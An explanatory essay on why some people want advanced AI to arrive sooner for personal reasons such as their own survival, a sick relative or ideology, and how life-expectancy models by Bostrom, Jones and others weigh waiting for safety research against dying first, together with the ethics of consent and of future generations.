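# Wanting Faster AI for Personal Reasons, and What It Means for AI Safety Policy

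## What it means to want faster AI for personal reasons

Some people want advanced artificial intelligence to arrive soon because they hope it will benefit them, or someone they love, while they are still alive. They often hope for medical advances, since machines far more intelligent than any human researcher might cure the diseases of old age, and perhaps ageing itself. Some of them also think such machines could kill everyone, but would accept some of that risk for a chance at the cure. These preferences matter for safety policy because many proposals for making AI safer involve slowing its development.

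Suppose a 55-year-old woman expects to live about 25 more years. She believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, is close, and that it will either cure ageing or wipe out humanity. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and that a cure would give her 200 more years, launching now offers her 100 years on average, compared with 25 if superintelligence is never built. Counting only her own years, launching gives her more years on average at any risk below 87.5 per cent. That threshold is her acceptable risk, the highest chance of catastrophe at which she would still launch.

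Suppose that 40 more years of safety research would cut the danger to one in a hundred. For humanity over the long run, that looks well worth the wait, but she would probably die before the researchers finished. A calculation based only on her own survival leaves out her children, her neighbours and everybody not yet born, and she may well decide that it should not settle what she wants from governments.

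### Personal reasons and other reasons

Personal survival is one of several things a person might want from faster AI. *Immortalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds a philosophy on it. The essay argues that death gravely harms the person who dies, that AI is bringing a remedy within reach, and that the odds of getting there depend on how much effort people put in, so it is rational to put in a great deal. In the best outcome, believers and their loved ones live as long as they like. This argument doesn't by itself support rushing AI, because a catastrophe would kill the immortalist too, and two of the essay's other suggestions, funding longevity research and signing up for cryonics (freezing the body at death in the hope of later revival), put nobody else in danger.

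Some people want faster AI because a relative is sick. A healthy 25-year-old could wait decades for safer AI, but her father cannot if he has Alzheimer's disease and perhaps four good years left. Her wish for faster AI is partly unselfish, which probably makes it easier to admit. It is also narrower than the immortalist's, because a treatment for one disease would satisfy it, with or without AI.

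Another motive is curiosity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted a blog commenter who wanted everything to go faster, without claiming this was better for the world, because it would improve his chance of experiencing a more technologically advanced future. Bostrom feared that many people felt the same way. Someone with this motive might get part of what he wants even from a launch that ends badly, since he would have seen it happen.

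Wealth and glory are different again, because they go only to the people who build or own the AI. A founder who wants to be first has a reason to outrun his rivals whether or not he cares about living much longer, and a slowdown that applied equally to every company might trouble him much less than one that applied only to his.

People also want faster AI for reasons that have little to do with their own lives. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. A 90-year-old doctor with a year to live could want AI to arrive in time to save others, with almost no personal stake. Others favour speed out of ideology. Followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, want the fastest possible technological progress, especially in AI. Some nationalists mainly want their own country to develop advanced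 AI before a rival does.

Some people don't believe in the danger. Estimates of the risk differ so widely that this alone could explain much of the desire for faster AI. The philosopher Émile Torres compares two of them. Toby Ord, another philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, puts the chance of annihilation above 95 per cent. A person who thinks even Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high could want AI quickly without being selfish or ideological, because she sees hardly any risk to weigh against the benefits.

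One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what would remove the hurry.

| Reason for wanting speed | Who or what it is for | What would remove the hurry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own survival | Oneself | Another route to a much longer life, or a belief that AI is the likelier killer |
| A sick or ageing relative | One person, or a few | A treatment from any source |
| Wishing to see the event | Oneself | Confidence of living long enough anyway |
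| Wealth or glory | Oneself | Losing any chance of being first, or a rule that holds rivals back too |
| Concern for all living people | Everyone now alive | Evidence that a delay would save more of them than it cost |
| Ideology | A movement or a nation | Loss of faith in the cause, or a treaty that binds the rival nation |
| Disbelief in the danger | Anyone | Evidence that the danger is real |

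People often have several of these motives at once. A researcher can have an ailing mother, shares in the company and a sincere concern for strangers, and may not know which of them is the reason they want faster AI.

A personal stake does not always lead people to want faster AI. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives his age as 58 and writes about his chances of surviving to 65 rather than dying before then in an AI apocalypse. He is three years older than the woman in the example and is also thinking about his remaining years, but he calls accelerationism abhorrent under present circumstances. They differ mostly in how likely they think the disaster is and how soon they think it might come.

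### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single system that could take over from an accountant, a chemist and a programmer would be an example. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses a similar standard of machines general enough to replace almost all human labour. Andy Fitch's interview with Bostrom, *Letter from Utopia*, starts from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Such a machine might work out in a week a treatment that the world's laboratories would have needed 50 years to find. The border between AGI and superintelligence is vague, and Bostrom declines to draw it in his 2026 paper because his argument doesn't depend on where it falls.

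Radical life extension is medicine that slows or reverses ageing enough to add many decades or centuries of healthy life. A therapy that gave a 75-year-old the body of a 25-year-old would count. The sort of repair that Bostrom imagines, such as regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost, would also count if doctors could keep repeating it. A heart drug that adds three years would not.

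*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific but probably not existential, since the survivors could rebuild. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might be existential even if it killed no one. A purely self-interested person has much less reason to care about this second kind of existential risk, because she would lose little that matters to her if she lived on in comfort while humanity lost its long-term future.

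The last two terms concern who counts morally. On the person-affecting view, as used here, only the interests of people who already exist count, so a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, even if the child would have been happy. On the impersonal view, people who may exist later also count, so extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent all the good lives that could have followed. Beckstead (2013) gives a strong version of this view in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argues that what matters most, in expectation, is the path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years.

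The person-affecting view leaves out people who will be born later, even though it is certain that there will be some. Bostrom explains in a footnote that almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different sperm fertilise different eggs and different people are born. A person born in 2150 after a reckless decision can't easily complain of it, because somebody else would have been born if the decision had been careful.

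The person-affecting view differs from selfishness, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who holds the view must give a stranger on another continent the same weight as herself, whereas a selfish person counts only her own life. The two often recommend the same policy, because nearly everyone alive faces the same death from ageing, but they can disagree when people's stakes differ. A 75-year-old who thinks only of herself will accept a gamble that is bad for most of the world's 15-year-olds, while a person-affecting planner has to count the 15-year-olds.

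*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. Better safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce the overall danger. For example, a developer who would refuse to launch at a 60 per cent risk may go ahead if a new technique cuts it to 30 per cent, which humanity as a whole should still reject.

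### From transhumanist hope to policy dispute

The hope of escaping old age is much older than computers; *Immortalism* opens with Descartes, who thought that knowledge might free people from the infirmities of age. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, began to predict when that hope might be fulfilled. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler placed his hopes in machines built atom by atom. The writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that a "technological singularity" was coming, a point at which superhuman intelligence would transform the world, and Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec also wrote books forecasting machine intelligence. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that many leading technologists gave a fairly high probability to a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing within several decades. Readers then in their thirties or forties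 could work out whether they were likely to live to see either one.

Bostrom's own paper uses numbers to set out the conflict between speed and safety. Our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, every second of delay in settling them forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. That is an argument for speed, but on the impersonal view safety matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up almost none of that time, whereas extinction forfeits all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

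Bostrom then reran the argument for person-affecting utilitarians, who count only people alive today. If none of those people will live long enough to enjoy the far future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. That is a huge disaster, but it is comparable with poverty and disease and needn't dominate everything else. If some of them might live that long, they could gain far more. Given forecasters' poor record, Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1 per cent, and even a 1 per cent chance of perhaps billions of subjective years could outweigh an ordinary lifespan. Person-affecting utilitarians therefore still have strong reason to care about safety, since a catastrophe would destroy that future, but they have to balance it against reaching that future before people alive today die.

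The strength of the personal case for faster AI depends on whether extra centuries of life keep their value. Bostrom conceded that extra money has diminishing returns, remarking that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but he saw no clear reason why the same must be true of added health and mental power. Someone who would be content with 120 good years has far less to gain from gambling on faster AI than someone who wants ten thousand.

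In a blog post also titled *Astronomical Waste*, Peter (2007) endorsed the case for preventing extinction under most reasonable ethical systems that "aren't completely selfish or very parochial". That qualification excludes the woman of 55 if she counts only her own years.

Bostrom returned to the question in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the relevant chapter: faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad on the impersonal view, because it leaves less time to learn how to control the machines, while the person-affecting view favours speed, because people now alive are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology may save them. The post also makes the good point that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life through some specific technology, people who hold the person-affecting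 view should start to fear catastrophe again, since they now have centuries to lose. Risky AI appeals most to people who see no other way to avoid death, so progress in ordinary longevity medicine ought to weaken its appeal.

Until 2023, this was mostly discussed by philosophers and forum regulars. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that six months was far too little, and that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was, as Torres quotes it, that "literally everyone on Earth will die". A government might now actually order a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying the most capable systems.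 Anyone who expected AI to cure ageing could estimate how many deaths each month of delay would add.

### Why motives are hard to observe

An observer can infer very little about people's reasons from their policy positions. The woman of 55, the doctor of 90 and the e/acc enthusiast could all sign the same petition against a pause. Published arguments aren't much better as evidence. Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting standpoint throughout and mostly favours moving fast, but in the LessWrong discussion of it he told a critic that he would not argue that this standpoint is the correct one. He thought it might be one component of a more plausible view and so worth working out on its own, which means the paper does not show that he wants faster AI for personal reasons.

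People asked directly may also misstate their motives. Few public figures would gain by announcing that they would risk everyone's life to lengthen their own, so some who think this may talk about helping the sick instead. Social scientists call this preference falsification, which means publicly misstating one's views because the real ones would be damaging to admit. People can also exaggerate their wish to live forever among friends who consider it bold. And many people have probably never worked out how much of their enthusiasm comes from self-interest and how much from concern for others.

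Estimating how common the personal motive is requires comparing kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Statements by AI leaders come from the people with the most influence, who also have the most reason to choose their words carefully. Anonymous surveys relieve some of that pressure, but asking how fast AI should go doesn't reveal why respondents want that speed. Experimenters can remind half of their subjects of death and see whether attitudes to technology shift, but a shift during an hour's session is very different from a settled political view. Online communities provide a record of candid discussion, but their members are self-selected. Lobbying and campaign spending show what someone will pay for, but a company with money at stake would pay for speed even if nobody there expected AI to extend their life.

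## How long a self-interested person would wait: the life-expectancy models

Anyone who wants AI soon in order to stay alive has to consider the chance that AI will kill her. She can calculate how much risk to accept, and how long to wait for it to fall, if she first estimates a few quantities that nobody really knows. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing is the fullest attempt at this calculation. He models the average person alive today, but his formulas need little more than a death rate and a level of risk, so they apply equally well to one person who cares about nobody else.

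### Launch now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never building it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left, which is the rounded difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine would hold everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent. At 0.07 per cent a year, people would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Most deaths at that age come from accidents and other external causes, so he is assuming that people would stop ageing but could still die in these ways.

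If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, life expectancy with a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This number is less shocking than it sounds, because it comes from comparing launching today with never launching, a choice hardly anybody faces. It also depends heavily on how much people would gain. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent (or 67 per cent if each year were also twice as good as now). When a reader on LessWrong took the model to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that this wording could be highly misleading. He meant only that life expectancy goes up at any risk below that level.

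### Choosing a date

In the more useful model, people can wait while the technology gets safer. Bostrom compares them to heart patients who can put off a dangerous operation until surgeons improve, but may die of the disease in the meantime.

Let p<sub>0</sub> be the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe. Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts this risk by a fixed proportion each year, so after t years it is p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r is the continuous rate of decline. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and a risk of 20 per cent becomes 18 per cent after one year and about 7 per cent after ten. The model also uses two mortality hazards, or yearly chances of dying. Before the launch the hazard is m<sub>0</sub>, which is 1/40 for someone with a life expectancy of 40 years, and after a successful launch it is m<sub>1</sub>, or 1/1,400.

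A person who plans to launch at time t can expect this many years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the years of ordinary life she expects before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years a successful launch would give her, multiplied by her chance of being alive at time t and by the chance that the launch goes well.

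Now suppose she considers waiting one more month. The month of research makes the launch a little safer, and she also gets to live the month. Against that, she might die during it and miss the prize altogether. While the risk is high, the safety gain is worth more than the danger of dying first. As the risk falls there is less of it left to remove, and the two sides balance when it reaches (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r). Working out how long the risk takes to get there gives the best launch date, t∗:

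t∗ = (1/r) · ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already at or below the balancing point and she should launch at once. Otherwise, the remaining wait gets shorter each time she reruns the model, because the risk has fallen and the balancing point hasn't changed. She therefore avoids a problem that worried a commenter on Bostrom's paper, in which a planner who reran the model every year would always get the answer "wait three more years" and never launch.

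Long waits make sense only when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take a while. Take a starting risk of 50 per cent and a life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, it is best in Bostrom's model to launch immediately, because waiting achieves so little. At 10 per cent a year the best wait is 9.4 years. At 50 per cent it is 3.9 years, and at 99 per cent about one year, because the research removes most of the risk quickly.

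Bostrom's main tables assume 40 years of remaining life. The following results, which are not in his paper, come from applying his formula to other remaining lifespans, with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year.

| Life expectancy without AI | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 years | 13% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years |
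| 40 years | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 25 years | 27% | None | 5.8 years |
| 10 years | 48% | None | 0.3 years |

For an Alzheimer's patient with four years left, the launch threshold would be about 70 per cent.

A selfish person who can wait should be much more careful than the now-or-never model suggests. The 55-year-old woman expected to live 25 more years, or 200 more with a cure for ageing. When her only alternative was never having superintelligence, she accepted any risk below 87.5 per cent. If she can wait while the risk falls by a tenth each year, she should wait until it reaches 24 per cent.

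For some people, launching at slightly the wrong time makes little difference to life expectancy. Someone with 40 years left and a starting risk of 20 per cent has a life expectancy of 1,120 years if she launches today, and waiting the optimal eight months adds less than one year. Waiting four years, which would suit a person with 60 years left, would reduce her life expectancy by about 1.5 per cent, but it would reduce that of the person with ten years left by 27 per cent.

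A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper programmed the model and asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. (The reader also found an error in the paper, where a wait given as 14.3 years should be about 31.4.) With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years. So even if the formula is right, a little concern for others leads to quite a different policy.

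### Discounting, better lives and caution

The basic model gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same value as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life now, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The now-or-never threshold then falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety improving at 10 per cent a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

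Life after a successful launch might also be better, which would shorten the wait. If each year were twice as good as a year is now, the 2.6-year wait would disappear, and the wait at a starting risk of 50 per cent would shrink from 11.3 years to 6.7. At the same rates, however, no improvement in quality would justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34 per cent, because the better life would be after a successful launch, the more a person could lose by launching too early. A large difference in quality can even reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

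Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, but the basic model treats it as a fair bet. Bostrom therefore accounts for caution by making each extra year worth a bit less than the one before. He sets the strength of this effect at 0.26, based on health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. With discounting and the doubled quality of life still included, the best wait becomes 1.1 years if the starting risk is 20 per cent and 8.4 years if it is 50 per cent.

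Somebody with this parameter is still fairly bold. She would turn down the coin toss but accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining life, and plenty of people would surely refuse that too. Bostrom's conclusion that realistic caution changes little relies on economists' estimates for ordinary lifespans, and it is unclear how well these apply to gambles for a thousand years of life.

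### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom's more elaborate model drops two assumptions made so far, that superintelligence could be launched today and that safety improves at a steady pace. In phase 1, nobody can build AGI yet, and safety researchers have to practise on weaker systems. In phase 2, AGI exists and its developers choose how long to hold it back. He expects safety work to go fastest just after phase 2 begins, because researchers can then test the AGI itself and use it to help them.

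In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of phase 2, by 25 per cent a year for the next year, by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. The first two stages cut the risk roughly in half. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10 per cent a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years when a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and 3.6 months when it would carry a 20 per cent risk.

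Waits of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in the tables because those are the points at which the assumed stages end. The first stage lasts 3.6 months, the second one year and the third five years. It is sensible to wait while safety work is going well and launch when it slows down, but the exact waiting times mostly reflect the stage lengths Bostrom chose. If the burst of rapid progress lasted three years instead of four months, the recommended pause would probably lengthen to match.

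When Bostrom also lets the planner speed up phase 1, the best strategy is often to reach AGI as early as possible and then pause. With AGI five years off and a 20 per cent risk, the best launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise would, after a pause of 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is perhaps the paper's most practical result for a self-interested person, because wanting fast development is compatible with wanting a pause before release. The strategy only works if somebody can stop at that point, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

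His last refinement adds safety tests. The planner no longer knows how dangerous the system is and starts out treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, she runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. She launches sooner after passes and later after failures. In the scenario with AGI five years away and faster safety progress, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly, though the selfish planner still benefits from the better information.

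### Other models, and what money can buy

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own, has much the same structure, but the danger of waiting is that something other than AI destroys humanity, rather than that one person dies. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose that risk is 0.1 per cent a year and AI risk falls by a tenth each year. Humanity should then wait until the AI risk is about 1 per cent. An individual with 40 years left faces a yearly risk of death 25 times as large, and would launch when the AI risk was 19 per cent.

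Economists usually start from income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk higher living standards would be worth. He supposes that each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of ending the world. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, people should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000.

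That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra purchases, such as a second car, add less to their lives, and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion (γ).

| Risk aversion (γ) | How long to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
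| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the danger is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the target multiple drops to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people at all three levels of risk aversion should never switch the AI on.

Jones leaves out any growth that would happen without AI. Houlden (2024), in a commentary also titled *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. In one case, this cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15, because people whose incomes would grow anyway have less reason to gamble on AI.

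Longer life changes Jones's answer far more than money does. In an extended version of the model, he lets AI halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Even people with a γ of 2 or more, who would otherwise be very cautious, would then accept large risks. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the lives at stake, so they don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. A person who cared only about length of life would accept up to a 50 per cent risk to double it, or 25 per cent if she discounted future years at 1 per cent.

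Bostrom and Jones start from different assumptions, but both find that large risks become tolerable mainly because AI could lengthen lives. Their models therefore don't support everyone who wants AI soon for personal reasons. On most of Jones's figures, a person who already lives comfortably and mainly hopes that AI will make her richer should be quite cautious about the risk.

### How far to trust the numbers

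The size of the prize is the least certain assumption. Bostrom told a critic that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. But the exact figure matters little for timing. With 40 years left, a 20 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, a prize of a million years gives a launch threshold of 19 per cent, the same as 1,400 years after rounding. Cutting the prize to 200 years only lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.5 years.

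The best waiting time depends heavily on whether superintelligence defeats ageing or just improves medicine. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the same person should wait almost 11 years, until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent. Uncertainty about which will happen lengthens the wait less than one might expect. With a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1,400 years, and otherwise no gain, she would still wait only 2.8 years, because even a small chance of so many years dominates the average. People who dislike long shots may reasonably reject this argument.

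The model also assumes that everyone receives the benefits of superintelligence immediately. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment. Everyone else would then bear the risk and gain only whatever other benefits AI brought. Bostrom expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to delay the medical benefits of systems just short of AGI, but he assumes that mortality falls as soon as superintelligence launches. If treatments took another ten years to arrive, the person with a life expectancy of ten years would have only about a 37 per cent chance of living to receive them. Another commenter thought that some failures could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. Early death is the worst possible outcome in the basic formula, so adding such failures would favour a later launch.

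There may also be other ways to defeat ageing. If ordinary medicine had a one-in-ten chance of delivering the same 1,400 years, the now-or-never threshold would drop from 97 to 87 per cent. A commenter complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case instead of including it in the main calculation. Bostrom does work through one example, in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Delaying the launch by 50 years might then make sense, since most of them could expect to live to see it.

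The assumption of a constant hazard is a less obvious problem, but it may be the most serious. The formula gives someone with 40 years left a 1-in-40 chance of dying this year, and the same chance every year after that. But most people with 40 years left are around 40 years old and very unlikely to die soon. A 1-in-40 hazard applied to 8.2 billion people would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, while the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year.

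This matters because the only drawback of waiting is the chance of dying before the launch. Suppose a person's risk of death is one in 600 this year and doubles every eight years, which is roughly how human mortality behaves and still gives her about 40 years to live. Everything else stays the same, with a launch risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Her best wait rises from eight months to about 14 years, and the risk she faces at launch drops from 19 per cent to 4.5 per cent. An old person with ten years left on the same pattern already has about a 5 per cent risk of dying this year, and should still launch at once. Self-interest is therefore a sound reason to hurry for the old and the gravely ill, but a much weaker one for people in middle age than the formula implies.

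The pace of safety research is the third big unknown. Nobody has measured how fast the chance of catastrophe falls, or shown that it falls by a steady percentage. Some of the risk may be impossible to remove. If that were true of half the initial 20 per cent, the person with 40 years left in Bostrom's formula should launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay. Progress also depends on how many people work on the problem and what resources they have, so some years of waiting would reduce the risk more than others. If developers kept making the systems more powerful during the wait, the risk might not fall at all.

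### What one person can change

A person who has worked out her ideal launch date can usually do almost nothing to bring it about. If the work of 100,000 people together brings superintelligence forward by one year, each of them is responsible for about five minutes. Suppose one of them has a life expectancy of ten more years, with a constant yearly risk of death, and the launch is ten years away. She has about a 37 per cent chance of living to see it, and bringing it forward by five minutes adds less than one in two million to that chance.

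She could do far better by looking after her health. If quitting smoking or treating her blood pressure cut her yearly risk of death by a tenth, her chance of living to the launch would rise from 37 to about 41 per cent. Bostrom agreed with a commenter that progress in cryonics or, better still, longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing preservation methods work. Hardly anyone uses them, but signing up gives a person some insurance against dying too early.

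Safety work may also serve her better than speed. If 10,000 researchers could together cut the risk at launch from 20 to 10 per cent, each one's share of the reduction would be one in 100,000. She benefits only if she is still alive at launch, which lowers the figure to about one in 270,000. That is tiny, but more than ten times what she would get from her five minutes. The sizes of the two groups are guesses, and other guesses could reverse the order, but only very implausible ones would make either option benefit her about as much as giving up cigarettes.

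The case for safety is stronger for a whole country than for one person, because a country can change the odds. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American regulators typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. He then allows for the likelihood that much of the spending would achieve nothing. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent, research can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best budget is still 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade. It is at least 1 per cent in most of his scenarios, and the exceptions are mainly those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. He leaves future generations out of all these figures. Even entirely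 selfish voters, including those who want AI soon, should therefore want to pay for a lot of safety research.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) points out that the personal downside of adding to the danger can be small next to the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future. One engineer has so little effect that joining a leading AI company barely changes her own chance of dying in a catastrophe, yet she gets the whole salary. If she is selfish, neither the hope of living for centuries nor the fear of extinction gives her much reason to choose one way or the other.

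A few people, such as the heads of the leading companies and some politicians, might be able to move the launch date by months. If one of them had a life expectancy of ten years and moved the launch from ten years away to nine and a half, their chance of living to see it would rise by about two percentage points. That is half the gain from the healthier habits, and it would leave six months less for safety work.

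## Whether a personal stake can justify a risk to everyone

A heart patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only her own life, but someone who launched superintelligence to save herself would also risk everyone else's. She can't use a formula for her own life expectancy to determine whether she has the right to do that.

### Consent

Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) opens with a hypothetical taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thinks a company about to release a potentially catastrophic AI has even more reason to hold back. The AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but the company doesn't know the odds, it is risking eight billion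 lives instead of four, and it hasn't asked the people it is putting at risk.

People who want AI soon in order to survive might say the example leaves them out. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, she and perhaps her relatives might accept a 1 per cent risk to save five minutes, but they would still expect the driver to ask first.

It is harder to say how anyone could ask the whole world for consent. In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. Häggström accepts that this doesn't carry over to large projects, because hardly any would go ahead if everybody had a veto. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who objects that anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, since people can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand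 it. In his 2026 essay, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Even if 60 per cent of humanity voted to launch, more than three billion people would face a risk that they had rejected or were too young to vote on. But countries already use majorities to decide things that people can't choose separately, such as whether to go to war.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker answers those who think it is simply wrong to endanger others. Drivers sometimes run people over, and anyone who chats with a friend may pass on the flu. Since we accept these risks, he argues, the possibility that AI might kill people isn't enough to rule it out, and we have to argue about the numbers.

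Häggström agrees that the size of the risk matters, and says he wouldn't object to a risk of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. He discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest extinction risk that a person would accept for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

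Decker's examples also leave out the rules that make everyday risks tolerable, such as speed limits and bans on drunk driving. Most of the people cars endanger also benefit from cars. A better reply to Häggström is that a pause lacks consent too, since a 90-year-old woman who dies waiting for a cure never agreed to wait.

### People who would come later

A reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper pointed out that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Suppose a Roman emperor had owned a potion with a 10 per cent chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 more years and a 90 per cent chance of killing them all. For people with 40 years left, taking it would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 140 years. It would also probably have prevented the birth of everyone who has lived since.

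Bostrom's now-or-never model can be extended to show how much posterity matters, though his paper does not do this. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as V extra years of her own life, and assume that humanity will survive if nobody builds superintelligence. Not launching is then worth 40 + V years to her, while a launch with a risk x of human extinction is worth (1 − x)(1,400 + V) years on average. The launch is better for her only if x is below 1,360/(1,400 + V).

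V may be hard to estimate for a real person, but one can ask what she would sacrifice. Someone with 40 years left should be willing to give them all up to cut the risk of extinction by 40/V. The table also shows how long she should wait if she can choose the date, assuming the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Value of humanity's survival (V) | Highest risk she would accept, now or never | Best wait if she can choose the date | Cut in extinction risk for which she would give up her life |
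| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 years | 97% | 8 months | None would be enough |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 7 years | 2.9 percentage points |
| 14,000 years | 9% | 28 years | 0.3 percentage points |
| 140,000 years | 1% | 56 years | 0.03 percentage points |

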